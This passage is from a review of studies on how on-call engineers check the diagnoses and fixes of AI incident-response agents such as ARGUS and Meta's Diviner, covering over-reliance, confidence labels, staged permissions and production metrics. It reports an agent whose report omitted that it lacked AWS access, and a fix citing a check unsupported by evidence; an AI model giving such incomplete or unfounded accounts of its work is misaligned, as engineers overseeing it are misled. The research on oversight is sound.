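| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who learn better may also have asked better questions. Still, the lowest-scoring group worked most like an engineer who keeps asking an agent what is wrong and what to try next.

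The experiment measured how people learn a new skill over half an hour, so it doesn't show how fast experienced engineers lose skills they already have. It is most relevant to new members of an on-call rota and to services that a team has just taken over. It supports one half of Bainbridge's argument about automation and skill, that people who let a machine do the work don't learn to do it. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents than with the chat assistant in their experiment, because agents require less thought from the user.

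Managers can't easily see this loss in an engineer's results. Yao (2026) makes this point in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests. Two people can submit equally good solutions with AI help even though only one has learned from the practice. The data are observational, and Yao inferred AI use from patterns such as fewer retries, but the findings fit the idea that testing people without AI can reveal the difference.

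On-call teams that replay old incidents for practice could use the replays as such tests, provided that the agent is really switched off. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% still did, despite stricter instructions.

### Predictions for incident tools

None of these experiments tested engineers responding to a failing service, so the following predictions about how interface features would work in that setting are inferences.

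| Feature | Prediction | Basis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link that opens the decisive graph | Engineers reject more wrong diagnoses, but only if the graph would look different were the diagnosis wrong | Highlighted paths helped in large mazes, and written ones didn't | Engineers accept as many wrong diagnoses with the link as without it |
| A longer written explanation | Engineers accept more diagnoses, both right and wrong | Explanations of beer reviews and logic questions | Engineers accept only more right ones |
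| The agent's answer stays hidden until the engineer names a suspect | Engineers accept fewer wrong diagnoses and reject a few more right ones | Cognitive forcing with the meal photographs | Engineers repeat the agent's mistakes just as often |
| Rival hypotheses beside the main one | Engineers doubt the agent more, but find the true cause more often only if the report includes a test that separates the rivals | Arguments for two answers reduced agreement with an unsure AI without improving accuracy | A bare list of rivals improves accuracy |
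| Free editing of plans | Engineers repair some bad plans and damage some good ones | The currency and alarm errands | Editing never makes a good plan worse |

Links to evidence look most promising, provided they lead to something an engineer can test. Gor and colleagues found that explanations citing specific clues in the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But players also trusted explanations that merely contained quotations, even though the presence of quotations did not predict whether the agent was right. A quoted log line could likewise win an engineer's trust without good reason, so the link should open the comparison that would expose a mistake, such as memory use on both payment versions.

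Whether a hidden first answer is worthwhile depends on how long it takes. Suppose that an agent is right in 80 of 100 incidents and that, as before, accepting a wrong diagnosis loses 40 minutes and rejecting a right one loses 20. If the effects of cognitive forcing carried over exactly, engineers would correct another 19% of the 20 wrong diagnoses, saving 152 minutes, but would also reject another 5% of the 80 right ones, losing 80 minutes. The net gain would be 72 minutes over 100 incidents, or about 43 seconds each, so the step would save time overall only if it took less than that.

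Engineers can avoid most of this delay by naming a suspect while the agent is still working. A four-minute investigation leaves plenty of time to type "probably the database". But the trivia results suggest that the engineer may become too sure of that suspect if the agent then mentions it too, so the tool should show the strongest evidence against it first.

A company could test these predictions by replaying old incidents with known causes, showing each display to half of the engineers and including some diagnoses that it knows to be wrong. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 64% to 48%, it would need about 150 reviews of wrong diagnoses per display, and more if the same few engineers did all of them. An agent that is wrong in one incident out of five would take about 750 ordinary incidents per display to produce that many, so the company would have to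 select wrong diagnoses on purpose. The replay would also need correct diagnoses, because otherwise a display that only made engineers more suspicious would appear to improve their reviews.

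## Interviews and user studies with on-call engineers

Few researchers have asked on-call engineers what they think of operations agents. Their studies are small, and most took place at the company that built or hosted the tool. But the participants know their own systems and would have to deal with the agent's mistakes. The most detailed study evaluates ARGUS, the agent that posts its diagnoses in Slack.

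### ARGUS on ten injected faults

Senja and colleagues created ten faults in a test cluster and had ARGUS, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate each one once. The cluster copied the development environment of an anonymous company. Three of the faults set off the same alert, which means too few copies of a program are running. In one, the configuration named a program version that didn't exist. In another, a health check always failed, and in the third, a command used a size format that the installed tool didn't accept. The alert's name was not enough to tell these causes apart, but ARGUS distinguished them by reading the configuration and recent events.

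ARGUS identified the correct cause in all ten cases, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%. Most of the faults were configuration errors, so the result may not carry over to faults such as a slow memory leak. Of the 82 tool calls, 75 succeeded and seven failed because the agent lacked permissions or credentials.

Two raters then scored the reports. An on-call engineer from the company settled their disagreements and overruled some scores they had agreed on.

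| Question | Fully | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the report name the exact fault? | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Does the evidence support every claim about the cause? | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Could an engineer carry out the fixes as written? | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The first row uses a stricter standard than the "ten out of ten" figure. In one of the two partly correct reports, ARGUS identified the program that kept crashing but missed a reference to its configuration.

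One of the two failed fixes was a list of general connection checks without commands, including a check of the company's password store, which appeared nowhere in the evidence. The other was a command for Amazon's image registry, a store of packaged programs, but the program came from a different registry. Both raters, who didn't have to run the fixes, had given them full marks before the engineer overruled them.

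### Why engineers doubted the fixes

Senja and colleagues also showed a selection of the reports to six on-call engineers at the company. The engineers had about 4 to 18 years of experience, and the busiest handled around 30 incidents a month. All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but questioned the recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it".

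This is the study's central finding, and the interviews support it better than the scores do. Eight reports named the exact fault and seven had fully usable fixes, a difference of only one, but the engineers expressed much stronger doubts in the interviews.

They may still have been right, because a wrong fix can do more damage than a wrong diagnosis. Under the earlier rule for when to check, a 5-minute check that catches 70% of errors is worthwhile below 82% reliability if a mistake loses 40 minutes, and below 97% if it loses four hours. An engineer who thinks the diagnosis and the fix are each 90% reliable could therefore sensibly accept the diagnosis and check the fix.

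Fixes also depend on facts that telemetry doesn't contain, such as whether the shop's new payment release changed the database.

Engineers sometimes decline a suggested fix for reasons other than distrust, so counting unused fixes can overstate distrust. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes interviews with nine Google developers about an agent that explains and repairs failures in their code, which isn't on-call work. One developer praised the workflow but applied the suggested fix by hand to save time and avoid a conflict with other edits.

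Engineers responded better to advice on what to investigate next. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) asked six practitioners at Westermo, a network equipment maker, to judge an agent's reports on failed overnight tests. The practitioners said the "Next Steps" section helped them understand the agent's interpretation and decide where to look. An operations agent could likewise list the next check separately from the next change, so that engineers who doubt the change don't also dismiss the check.

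### The eight themes of the ARGUS interviews

| Theme | Engineers who raised it | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and fix | All six | They rely on the diagnosis and question the fix |
| Access | Four | The failures they cited came from systems the agent couldn't reach |
| Unfamiliar systems | Some | The agent helps most where the engineer knows least |
| Length | Four | The report is too dense to read during an incident |
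| Confidence label | All six, divided | Some find it useful, others ignore it or consider it harmful |
| Time saved | Some | 20–30 minutes on unfamiliar messaging faults, 2–5 minutes on routine ones |
| Deciding to respond | Some | One could judge an off-hours alert without opening a laptop |
| Growth of trust | All six | The agent should get more permissions only after many correct results |

A real incident that one engineer described shows the access problem most clearly. A scheduled job had failed, and ARGUS correctly reported that Kubernetes couldn't download the job's image. A clean-up policy in Amazon's registry had deleted the image. ARGUS couldn't see the policy because it had no connection to the company's AWS account, and its report didn't mention that it lacked this access. An engineer who treated the report as complete might have uploaded the image again, only for the policy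 to delete it later.

The engineers considered such reports incomplete rather than wrong, and wanted ARGUS to have AWS access. Senja and colleagues conclude that the agent is limited mainly by its access to data, not by the model. That fits their ten tests, but Gopal and Krishnan attributed most errors on harder cases to reasoning. More access would have helped with the deleted image, but it wouldn't stop an agent from misreading the data it has.

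### Reading order and confidence labels

An ARGUS report starts with the incident's title and an explanation of the alert. It then gives the root cause, causal explanation, evidence, summary table and fixes, and ends with the confidence label and evidence coverage. During the interview, one engineer realised that they usually scroll to the summary first, then return to the top.

All but two of the engineers complained about the length of the reports. The exceptions were a very frequent user and someone who reads the reports after incidents. Engineers asked for one or two sentences at the top that they could read in ten seconds. They also wanted the affected program in bold or linked to its graph, and less repetition between the cause and its explanation.

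Practitioners at Westermo wanted the root cause first in meetings and the evidence first when investigating certain failures. They suggested initially hiding the reasoning steps, assumptions and limitations. Hiding the reasoning probably does little harm, but the limitations may include a fact that would change the engineer's mind. A short opening could include that fact, as in "Payment release suspected; database log not checked."

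The confidence label in ARGUS reflects how well its evidence-gathering went. Two engineers found the label useful, while three ignored it under stress or thought it could do harm. One warned that if the label is high too early, "we guide the team into the wrong direction". Several proposed that missing evidence should be able to lower the label, but nothing should raise it above what the evidence supports. Westermo's practitioners also found their agent's confidence value hard to interpret.

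### More permissions, one step at a time

All six ARGUS engineers wanted the agent to start with read-only access. After a long run of correct results, they would let it run commands from an approved list, then make changes that can only restrict access, and use workflows in which a person approves each action. None proposed full autonomy. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026), which draws on practitioners' accounts of many kinds of agents, describes similar rollouts that begin with simple tasks and expand as results come in.

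A team that wants to let its agent act later should start recording now which of the agent's fixes engineers used, changed or rejected. If the agent diagnoses incidents correctly for six months but engineers ignore its fixes, the team will have no evidence about the fixes.

### Nissist and its test with 20 engineers

Nissist, which An and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2024, turns written troubleshooting guides into steps that either software or an engineer carries out. It is older than today's agents, but its test involved more than three times as many on-call engineers as the ARGUS interviews.

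1. A language model rewrites each guide in a standard form, including an ordered list of actions.
2. It splits the list into small units called nodes. Each node contains the purpose of a step, the action, and links from its possible results to the next step.
3. It adds steps that engineers recorded in past incidents but never put in a guide.
4. During an incident, the engineer describes the problem, and Nissist finds the nodes whose purpose fits best.
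5. If software can perform the action, Nissist runs it and uses the result to choose the next node. Otherwise it hands the step to the engineer.

In one example, an engineer reports that one service has lost its connection to another. Nissist runs a query and finds that the network readings have been mostly zero for 30 minutes. The node links this result to a step that checks whether other clusters have the same problem. A different result would have led to a step from another guide, which an engineer might not have thought to open.

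The 20 participants included new and experienced engineers. Each handled five incidents, some with Nissist and some by hand. For each incident, equal numbers of participants used Nissist and worked by hand.

| Measure | Simple incidents | Hard incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without human help | 77.19% | 52.63% |
| Steps that needed a person | 11.28% | 15.79% |
| Turns | 2.56 | 5.74 |
| Reduction in time compared with working by hand | 98.93% | 94.85% |

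An and colleagues don't give the original times, but if solving a simple incident by hand took 20 minutes, a 98.93% reduction would leave 13 seconds. That is too short for an engineer to compare the agent's actions with the guide, so the study measured the automation's speed, not how well people supervised it. An and colleagues also don't report whether anyone noticed a wrong step.

The success rates are also hard to reconcile with the design. Twenty engineers and five incidents give 100 attempts, of which 50 used Nissist. But a success rate of 77.19% is only possible with at least 57 attempts. An and colleagues don't explain what they counted.

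### Engineers' ratings at other companies

Most other papers on these systems contain only brief feedback from engineers. For *AutoTSG*, Microsoft researchers invited 30 on-call engineers to an interview in 2022, and ten accepted. These ten had handled an average of 1,852 incidents each, and all of them said that automating troubleshooting guides would help. Engineers who like automation may have been more willing to be interviewed, and their support for the idea doesn't show that they would trust a particular result.

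*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) describes Microsoft's RCACopilot and reports that most engineers who sent feedback were satisfied, but gives no numbers. More than 30 teams used the part that collects diagnostic data, while the part that predicts the cause ran in one email service. Many of the satisfied engineers may therefore never have seen a prediction. In *FLASH*, Zhang, Mittal and colleagues report as their main result that their agent's accuracy was on average 13.2% higher than that of other agents on 250 Microsoft incidents.

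In *RCAgent* (2023), Alibaba engineers rated AI agents' diagnoses of failed data-processing jobs from 0 (misleading) to 5 (exceptionally helpful), using cases that the company's existing rules couldn't solve. The best version of Alibaba's agent averaged 2.92, compared with 1.36 for a basic agent. The better design helped, but its diagnoses were still only moderately useful on average.

Three engineers at Lenovo gave higher marks in *OpsAgent* (2025), where they rated 150 reports from a live system on a scale of 1 to 5. The averages were 4.7 for relevance, 4.6 for consistency, 4.3 for clarity and 4.0 for rationality. The paper doesn't separate the ratings of right and wrong diagnoses, so it's unclear whether wrong reports also scored well for clarity, which would be a concern.

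Lenovo also found that engineers often needed more than a diagnosis to act. They wanted evidence and reasoning they could follow, much as Huawei's engineers wanted hints they could verify in Log-Insight.

### Sceptical engineers and the replies to them

*FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable ratings. Its system writes new troubleshooting guides from past Microsoft incidents, and 26 on-call engineers reviewed the guides.

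| Question | Positive answers |
|---|---|
| Is the guide clear? | 16 of 26 |
| Do the steps follow logically? | 11 of 26 |
| Is it factually accurate? | 11 of 26 |
| Is it complete? | 6 of 26 |
| Are you satisfied with it? | 5 of 26 |

Unnikrishnan and colleagues conclude that the guides are usable and emphasise their clarity. The engineers' answers support a harsher reading, since a clear guide with missing or wrong steps can be worse than an obviously rough one. FixItFlow may include a command only if an engineer typed it, character for character, in an earlier incident. This prevents invented commands, but a command from an earlier incident can still be wrong for the current one.

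The paper reports a net promoter score of −100 for the guides, the lowest possible, but this is probably not as bad as it looks. The score normally uses a scale from 0 to 10 and counts anyone who answers 6 or below as a critic. If the researchers applied that cutoff to their five-point answers, even a fully satisfied engineer would have counted as a critic.

A second complaint is that experienced engineers don't need the help. A senior engineer in the ARGUS study said the tool adds little when they recognise an alert from memory, and Westermo's practitioners said the same of familiar failures. Senja and colleagues reply that the main benefit comes with unfamiliar systems. An engineer who had joined three months earlier said an ARGUS report on a messaging fault gave enough detail to identify the next step.

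That reply creates a problem for oversight, because the engineers who gain most are also the least able to notice a mistake. The report on the messaging fault named the right cause, but it was one of the three reports whose evidence didn't fully support every claim, which a newcomer would have had trouble seeing. For unfamiliar systems, a team could ask the agent for a check that a newcomer can perform, or have someone who knows the system review the fix.

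Westermo's practitioners also worried about plausible wrong answers. If the agent calls something normal, one said, "then you might not even think about looking there". This influence could persist after the engineer puts the report aside. Lenovo's experience partly eases this concern, because engineers there found the evidence useful even when the diagnosis was wrong. Westermo's practitioners agreed that relevant log entries were among the most valuable parts of a report, whether or not they accepted the cause. A report can mislead an engineer and provide useful evidence in the same incident, which is another reason to read the evidence first.

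### What engineers report and what the tickets show

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) is one of the few studies that let readers compare engineers' impressions with records of their work. An AWS team of eight on-call engineers used an agent for 17 weeks, across 232 incidents. The agent consulted the runbooks and posted a first assessment on each ticket, typically within 36 seconds. From the ninth week, it also compared that assessment with what the engineers had done and suggested changes to the runbooks.

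The engineers said the agent helped them resolve problems faster, and they wanted to keep it. D'Antonio and Xie also report that resolution times fell, but combining their weekly figures gives a different result.

| Average time to resolve | First 8 weeks | Last 9 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic alarms | 4.2 days | 4.7 days |
| Customer requests | 7.8 days | 9.6 days |

These figures don't confirm the engineers' impression that incidents ended sooner, but they don't show that the agent slowed the team down either. Later incidents may have been harder, tickets can stay open for reasons unrelated to diagnosis, and the paper has no comparable figures from before the team began using the agent. The engineers may also have saved working time that the tickets don't record.

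The study includes one example of successful review, in which a reviewer rejected a runbook step the agent had proposed because it checked a log file that didn't exist in that system. Engineers do these reviews after an incident, when they have time to look things up, so the example doesn't show what they would catch while responding to an incident at night.

Stated trust has the same weakness. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust, a person's willingness to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, whether the system deserves it. Interviews can measure only trust. The ARGUS engineers were also judging a tool from their own workplace, which may have made them more polite, although they freely criticised its fixes, length and confidence label.

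What engineers say in an interview may not predict what they approve during an outage, as Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance suggests. Zhao and colleagues treat a user study as evidence that people use a system, not that it improves outcomes. Neither the ARGUS interviews nor the Westermo focus group measured how often engineers accepted a wrong diagnosis or a harmful fix. To find out whether interviews predict behavior, researchers would have to compare what engineers say about an agent with what the same engineers approve during incidents.

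## Measurements from agents in production use

Companies that run operations agents can record what an agent concluded, what the engineer did and what turned out to be wrong, so they are well placed to compare engineers' opinions with their decisions. So far they have mostly published how often their agents are right and how quickly incidents end. These figures come from real incidents, which makes them more relevant to on-call work than scores on injected faults, but they are much less useful for judging how well engineers review the agents' conclusions.

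### Diviner's diagnoses at Meta

Meta has published the most detailed results, for its advisory agent Diviner, which has assisted in several thousand incidents, including several hundred severe ones. Ghosh and colleagues scored only investigations with a reliable account of the true cause and a trace complete enough to inspect. This probably excludes some of the hardest incidents, because engineers never find the cause of some failures.

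A language model compares each saved investigation with the outcome that engineers reviewed, and gives three separate scores.

| Measure | Result | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact cause | 45% of cases | Naming the specific mechanism, not just the symptom or the affected component |
| Useful direction | 60% of cases | Narrowing the search to the right subsystem or mechanism |
| Groundedness | 80% on average | Claims and changes of hypothesis that follow from the cited evidence |

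If every exact diagnosis also counts as a useful direction, Diviner gave engineers a useful direction without the exact cause in another 15% of cases, and neither in 40%. The 80% groundedness figure is an average score, not the share of reports free of unsupported claims. Two experts scored a sample of cases without seeing the model's scores, and Meta corrects the scoring rules when experts find systematic errors. Ghosh and colleagues don't report how often the experts and the model agreed.

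Results varied widely with the type of fault.

| Cause of the incident | Exact cause | Useful direction | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, hardware and network | 55% | 65% | 80% |
| Traffic and scaling | 42% | 65% | 74% |
| Slow performance | 41% | 55% | 61% |
| Capacity and quotas | 40% | 55% | 69% |
| Code and deployments | 40% | 54% | 67% |
| Publishing of machine-learning models | 38% | 46% | 72% |
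| Memory leaks and exhausted resources | 30% | 45% | 66% |
| Experiments on users | 25% | 36% | 62% |

The shop's payment leak would fall into one of Diviner's weakest categories, so the agent's reliability there would be lower than the overall 45%. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to missing evidence. Diagnosing memory faults, for example, requires resource timelines, memory profiles and comparisons between servers, which the agent can't always retrieve.

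The overall groundedness average of 80% doesn't match the table, where one category scores 80% and all the others score less. The two sets of figures probably cover different cases or weight them differently, so the table is better for comparing types of fault than for checking the overall results.

Diviner took a median of 7.0 minutes to produce its first useful hypothesis, and 95% of these hypotheses arrived within 13.7 minutes. Final conclusions took a median of about 15 minutes. That can be too slow, since an experienced engineer may diagnose a familiar failure faster, and a correct answer has little value once service is restored. Meta therefore now starts some investigations from early alerts, before symptoms are serious enough to open an incident. In matched incidents, the early investigation finished first 95% of the time, with a median lead of about half an hour. This lead is based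 on when the report was ready, not when an engineer read it.

### Mitigation time with and without Diviner

Meta also measured the time from detecting an incident to mitigating it. In groups of services whose experts had written diagnostic procedures for Diviner, this time was about 52% lower (95% confidence interval 45.7% to 57.9%) for incidents in which the agent was invoked. In groups without such procedures, the reduction was 0 to 10%.

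The comparison is observational, because Meta didn't randomly choose which incidents got Diviner's help. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the incidents may also have differed in type, staffing or telemetry quality. The type of incident alone could matter a lot, since Meta's median mitigation time varies more than tenfold between causes.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that, with or without an agent, reversing a configuration change takes 20 minutes and repairing damaged data takes 200. If 80% of assisted incidents are configuration changes and the rest are damaged data, assisted incidents take 56 minutes on average. If only 40% of unassisted incidents are configuration changes, unassisted incidents take 128 minutes on average. Assisted incidents would then be 56% shorter even though the agent had no effect. A narrow confidence interval doesn't rule this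 out, because it accounts for chance but not for differences between the groups.

The written procedures probably helped, and the difference between onboarded and other groups is better evidence of this than the 52% reduction alone. If engineers simply tended to use Diviner on easy incidents, the other groups should also show a large reduction. But teams that find time to write procedures may also have better monitoring, and the engineers may have learned something from writing them.

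Engineering effort before mitigation fell by about 15% (interval 11.0% to 18.1%), much less than the time did. Meta doesn't separate time spent checking Diviner from other work, so the figure can't show whether review became quicker or more careful.

### A paired test of Diviner's software

To avoid comparing agents on different incidents, Meta ran a second comparison that gave several agents the same past incidents. It compared Claude using only its built-in abilities with Claude inside Diviner's harness, the software that supplies procedures, tools, incident history and rules for evidence. The agents received only what was available at the time of the alert, with saved tool responses where Meta had them.

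The harness raised the score for exact diagnosis by 11 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 20) and cut the average running time by 52%. Useful direction rose by 5 points and groundedness fell by 3, but both differences could be due to chance. The table's scores for Claude alone are derived from these differences.

| Configuration | Exact cause | Useful direction | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
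| Claude alone | 19% | 39% | 68% |
| Diviner's harness with Claude | 30% | 44% | 65% |
| Diviner's harness with Codex, OpenAI's agent | 31% | 47% | 74% |
| Diviner's operational configuration | 35% | 48% | 79% |

This is the strongest evidence that the harness improves diagnosis, but it gives less support to the idea that evidence records make an agent's claims better founded. With Claude, the harness produced more right answers but no clear change in groundedness. The operational configuration scored 11 points higher on groundedness than Claude alone, but Meta's comparison doesn't show which parts of that configuration made the difference. The records may still help an engineer find an unsupported claim, but the test didn't measure this because no engineers took part.

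### From a reviewed incident to a changed procedure

Meta uses the scored investigations to improve Diviner's written knowledge without retraining the model. The smallest piece is a "skill", instructions for one diagnostic check and how to interpret it. An update goes through these stages:

1. After mitigation, the scoring model compares the saved trace with the reviewed cause and labels the failures it finds.
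2. Software groups failures that recur in the same area and proposes the smallest change that could fix them. A missing check leads to a changed skill, and a badly ordered investigation leads to a changed workflow.
3. The old and new versions investigate the same past incidents, using the same saved tool responses. The new version must improve the target cases without making other relevant cases materially worse.
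4. The owner of the skill reads the proposed change, the incidents behind it and the replay results, then approves, revises or rejects it.
5. An approved change gets a new version number, and Meta can monitor it and reverse it.

In the shop, the scoring model might detect that the agent keeps ruling out releases more than a day old. The proposed fix could add one sentence to the skill for memory faults: "Include releases from the past seven days." The payment team would then check whether that sentence helped with old leaks and whether it made the agent attribute other incidents to harmless releases.

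Diviner's process has run more than 100 cycles and proposed about 30 new skills. Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them. Validation and replay had already removed the failures, so this figure doesn't measure the share of all machine-written proposals that were good. For example, if 100 proposals entered the process and 40 survived replay, a 90% acceptance rate would put 36 of the original 100 into use.

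As with Claude Code's permission prompts, a high approval rate also doesn't show how carefully people review.

Skills scored 20–40% higher after an update, and the overall score for useful direction rose by about 5%. Some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway, because Meta updates skills that have recently done badly, and a skill that had a run of unusually hard incidents will tend to score better on the next ones. Ghosh and colleagues say a proper test would compare the old and new versions on later incidents that were not used to write the update.

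*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that checking updates matters. Its system, OpsHarness, learns from engineers' verdicts on its diagnoses and tests each proposed lesson both on the incidents it came from and on a separate set. 37% of the proposed lessons failed these tests. The researchers compared three versions on public collections of known faults after a long series of cases, averaging the results over four models.

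| Version | Accuracy on the last group of cases |
|---|---|
| Learns, and tests lessons on separate cases | 83% |
| Doesn't learn | 43% |
| Learns, but adopts any lesson that helps on its own cases | 33% |

Careless learning produced worse results than no learning. In one cycle, after failing on several network faults, the agent learned to give network anomalies more weight. It then attributed processor and memory faults to the network, although it had previously diagnosed them correctly.

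Replay can't catch a mistake in the recorded cause, because it uses that cause as the right answer. Huang and colleagues describe an engineer at a cloud company who blamed a slow service on dropped database connections. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that repairing the database hadn't helped, and the cause turned out to be an overloaded processor elsewhere. If the engineer's first answer had gone into the record, an agent could have learned to make the same mistake. A team should therefore record a cause only after the repair has worked.

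### Runbook edits at Amazon

The AWS study by D'Antonio and Xie, which covered 232 tickets over 17 weeks, tested a simpler version of this loop. In the last nine weeks, the agent suggested runbook edits after engineers resolved a ticket. One of the team's eight on-call engineers had to turn a suggestion into a change, which then went through review like a code change.

As the earlier figures showed, average resolution times were no shorter in those nine weeks. The effect on the runbook was also mixed.

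| | First 8 weeks | Last 9 weeks, with suggested edits |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Changes to the runbook | 28 | 21 |
| Changes per ticket | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Length at the end | 75,662 words | 81,858 words |
| Specificity score at the end | 0.576 | 0.569 |

The runbook grew by a third over the study, from 61,392 words, but most of that growth came before the agent began suggesting edits. D'Antonio and Xie mention 28 changes in 17 weeks, but their weekly figures add up to 49, with 28 in the first eight weeks.

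The fall in changes per ticket doesn't prove that the suggestions discouraged anyone. The team had twice as many tickets, which left less time for writing, and it may already have filled the most obvious gaps. The specificity score is also weak evidence, because it measures how distinctive the words in each document are, and D'Antonio and Xie hesitate to interpret small differences in it as vagueness. They concede that their measurements don't prove the system led to more or better edits.

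The engineers reported that most suggestions were good enough to accept, though the study gives no acceptance rate. D'Antonio and Xie's most useful recommendation is that an agent shouldn't read its own feedback directly, because it can write something wrong, read it later and become more confident in it. Human review of the runbook interrupts that cycle, as long as the reviewer checks the suggestion against the system.

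### Kuaishou and Azure's network

The largest improvement in a detailed study comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. *KRCA* (2026) describes an agent that helps diagnose more than 2,000 alerts a day. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it identified both the faulty service and the type of failure in 82% of 483 emergency incidents, according to the engineers' later analysis. The average time to locate a cause fell from about 52 minutes before deployment to 11.8 minutes afterwards.

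That accuracy isn't comparable with Diviner's 45%, because Kuaishou's agent gets credit for naming a service and a category such as "slow database queries", while Diviner has to name the specific mechanism. The production figure is also higher than expected from Kuaishou's own test on 300 failures, where the agent's first answer had the right failure type 79% of the time, and so had both the type and the service right at most 79% of the time. The production incidents may have been easier, or the engineers may have scored the agent's answers more generously.

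Kuaishou measured the change in diagnosis time by comparing failures from 2024 to October 2025 with those of the following months, so new monitoring or a different mix of failures could account for part of the gain. The 77% fall is large enough that the agent probably contributed, but the study can't show how much.

Most of the wrong diagnoses Kuaishou describes fell into two groups. In one, an important service lacked a basic measurement such as availability, and the agent stopped tracing the fault too early. In the other, several services failed at once and the agent couldn't separate the cause from the noise. An engineer can recognise both situations without knowing the correct diagnosis, so either is a good reason to check the agent's diagnosis more carefully.

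The agent also delivers its findings in stages: a map of suspicious services in under 5 seconds, unusual measurements in under 10 seconds, and a full report in under 3 minutes. Kuaishou says this increased use and trust. Staging the findings could help engineers form their own view before they read the agent's conclusion, though the study didn't test that.

Microsoft's network team gives its agents more authority. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, reports that they resolve over 90% of well-understood failures without a person and act needlessly in fewer than 5% of cases. He doesn't report how many incidents these percentages cover or how many failures count as well understood. The design includes sensible criteria for giving an agent more authority, including how often engineers override it and how often its changes need reversing. Malik doesn't give the override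 rate, and says only that a small share of attempts ended in a rollback.

### Company claims

Vendors' own figures are more impressive and harder to interpret. AWS publishes results from Amazon's advertising business, based on internal data for April and May 2026. Across nine teams, the agent analysed 86% of tickets, investigation time fell by 58% and average resolution time by 33%. The number of incidents stayed stable, so a sudden drop in workload is a less likely explanation for the shorter times. But AWS doesn't describe a comparison group, and the 86% figure doesn't measure whether the analyses were right.

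On the same page, Amazon's audiobook company, Audible, claims 84% accuracy and says the agent was faster than human-only work in 81% of cases. Audible doesn't say what it counts as a correct diagnosis, and the definition can change the score. Diviner's results show that the same agent can score 45%, or 60% if a useful direction counts as correct.

Microsoft's figures show how loosely companies can define such claims. When Microsoft put Azure SRE Agent on general sale, it said its own services were saving over 20,000 engineering hours every month. AbdulAziz (2026), in *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows*, gives more than 50,000 hours over nine months, or about 5,600 a month. Both figures could be true if use grew very quickly towards the end, but Microsoft doesn't explain on either page how it counts a saved hour. By August, Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no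 always-on charges* (2026) gave a total of more than 1.5 million incidents, with "up to 50%" resolved without a person. That is a maximum, so the average could be much lower.

AbdulAziz also reports that engineers on one Azure product responded positively to 89% of the agent's diagnoses. This measures satisfaction, and an engineer may respond positively before anyone knows the cause. On another product, the time to mitigate incidents fell from an average of 40.5 hours to 3 minutes. The 40.5-hour average suggests that some incidents waited a long time for attention, so part of the gain may come from the agent starting work immediately.

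### Shorter incidents and worse review

Average resolution time is an unreliable measure even without an agent. In the Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations and statistical analysis to show that such averages are poorly suited to judging improvements or following trends in incidents. Two Datadog engineers, de Vesine and Luck, say these averages also create perverse incentives.

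In the Amazon runbook study, one week's tickets can determine whether the team appears to have improved. Automatic alarms in the first eight weeks took 4.2 days to resolve on average, but the average would have been 2.5 days without the third week, which had only 11 of the 68 alarms.

A fall in resolution time, even if measured perfectly, wouldn't show that engineers review an agent well. Suppose a team without an agent takes 60 minutes per incident. It then gets an agent whose diagnoses are right 80% of the time, and a right diagnosis lets engineers restore service in 20 minutes. As in earlier examples, acting on a wrong diagnosis wastes 40 minutes, after which the engineers need the usual 60. Checking a diagnosis takes 5 minutes. Checks catch 70% of wrong diagnoses but also lead engineers to reject 10% of right ones, and each of those mistaken rejections delays the repair by 20 minutes.

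| Over 100 incidents | No agent | Agent, nobody checks | Agent, engineers always check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to resolve | 60 minutes | 36 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | – | 20 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Right diagnoses rejected | – | 0 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Total time spent checking | – | 0 minutes | 500 minutes |

The agent shortens incidents by 40% even if nobody checks anything. The team that checks is one minute slower on average than the team that accepts every wrong diagnosis, so a manager who looked only at resolution time would prefer the team that doesn't check. Average resolution time doesn't include the harm done when a wrong diagnosis leads to an unnecessary change in production, such as a rollback that removes a security patch. The manager's preference might be reasonable if wrong diagnoses only caused delays.

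Incident timing may also stop too early. Restarting the payment service would end the checkout incident within minutes but leave the leak in place. If the alert returned two days later, the ticketing system might count two short incidents instead of one long one, which would lower the average incident duration.

### Measuring review in production

To measure review directly, a team needs to know how often engineers accept wrong diagnoses (over-reliance), how often they reject right ones (under-reliance), and how much time they spend checking, including checks that find nothing wrong.

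None of the deployment studies above reports even the first two of the three measures. A team needs both error rates because reducing one can raise the other. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) shows this in industrial fault diagnosis, where language models reviewed the answers of a specialised diagnostic tool. In one set of tests, the models' main failure was ignoring the tool when it was right. Telling them to weigh the two sources explicitly made them accept fewer wrong answers but miss more correct ones. People may behave differently, but a company that counted only wrong acceptances would not notice if its engineers were also missing correct answers.

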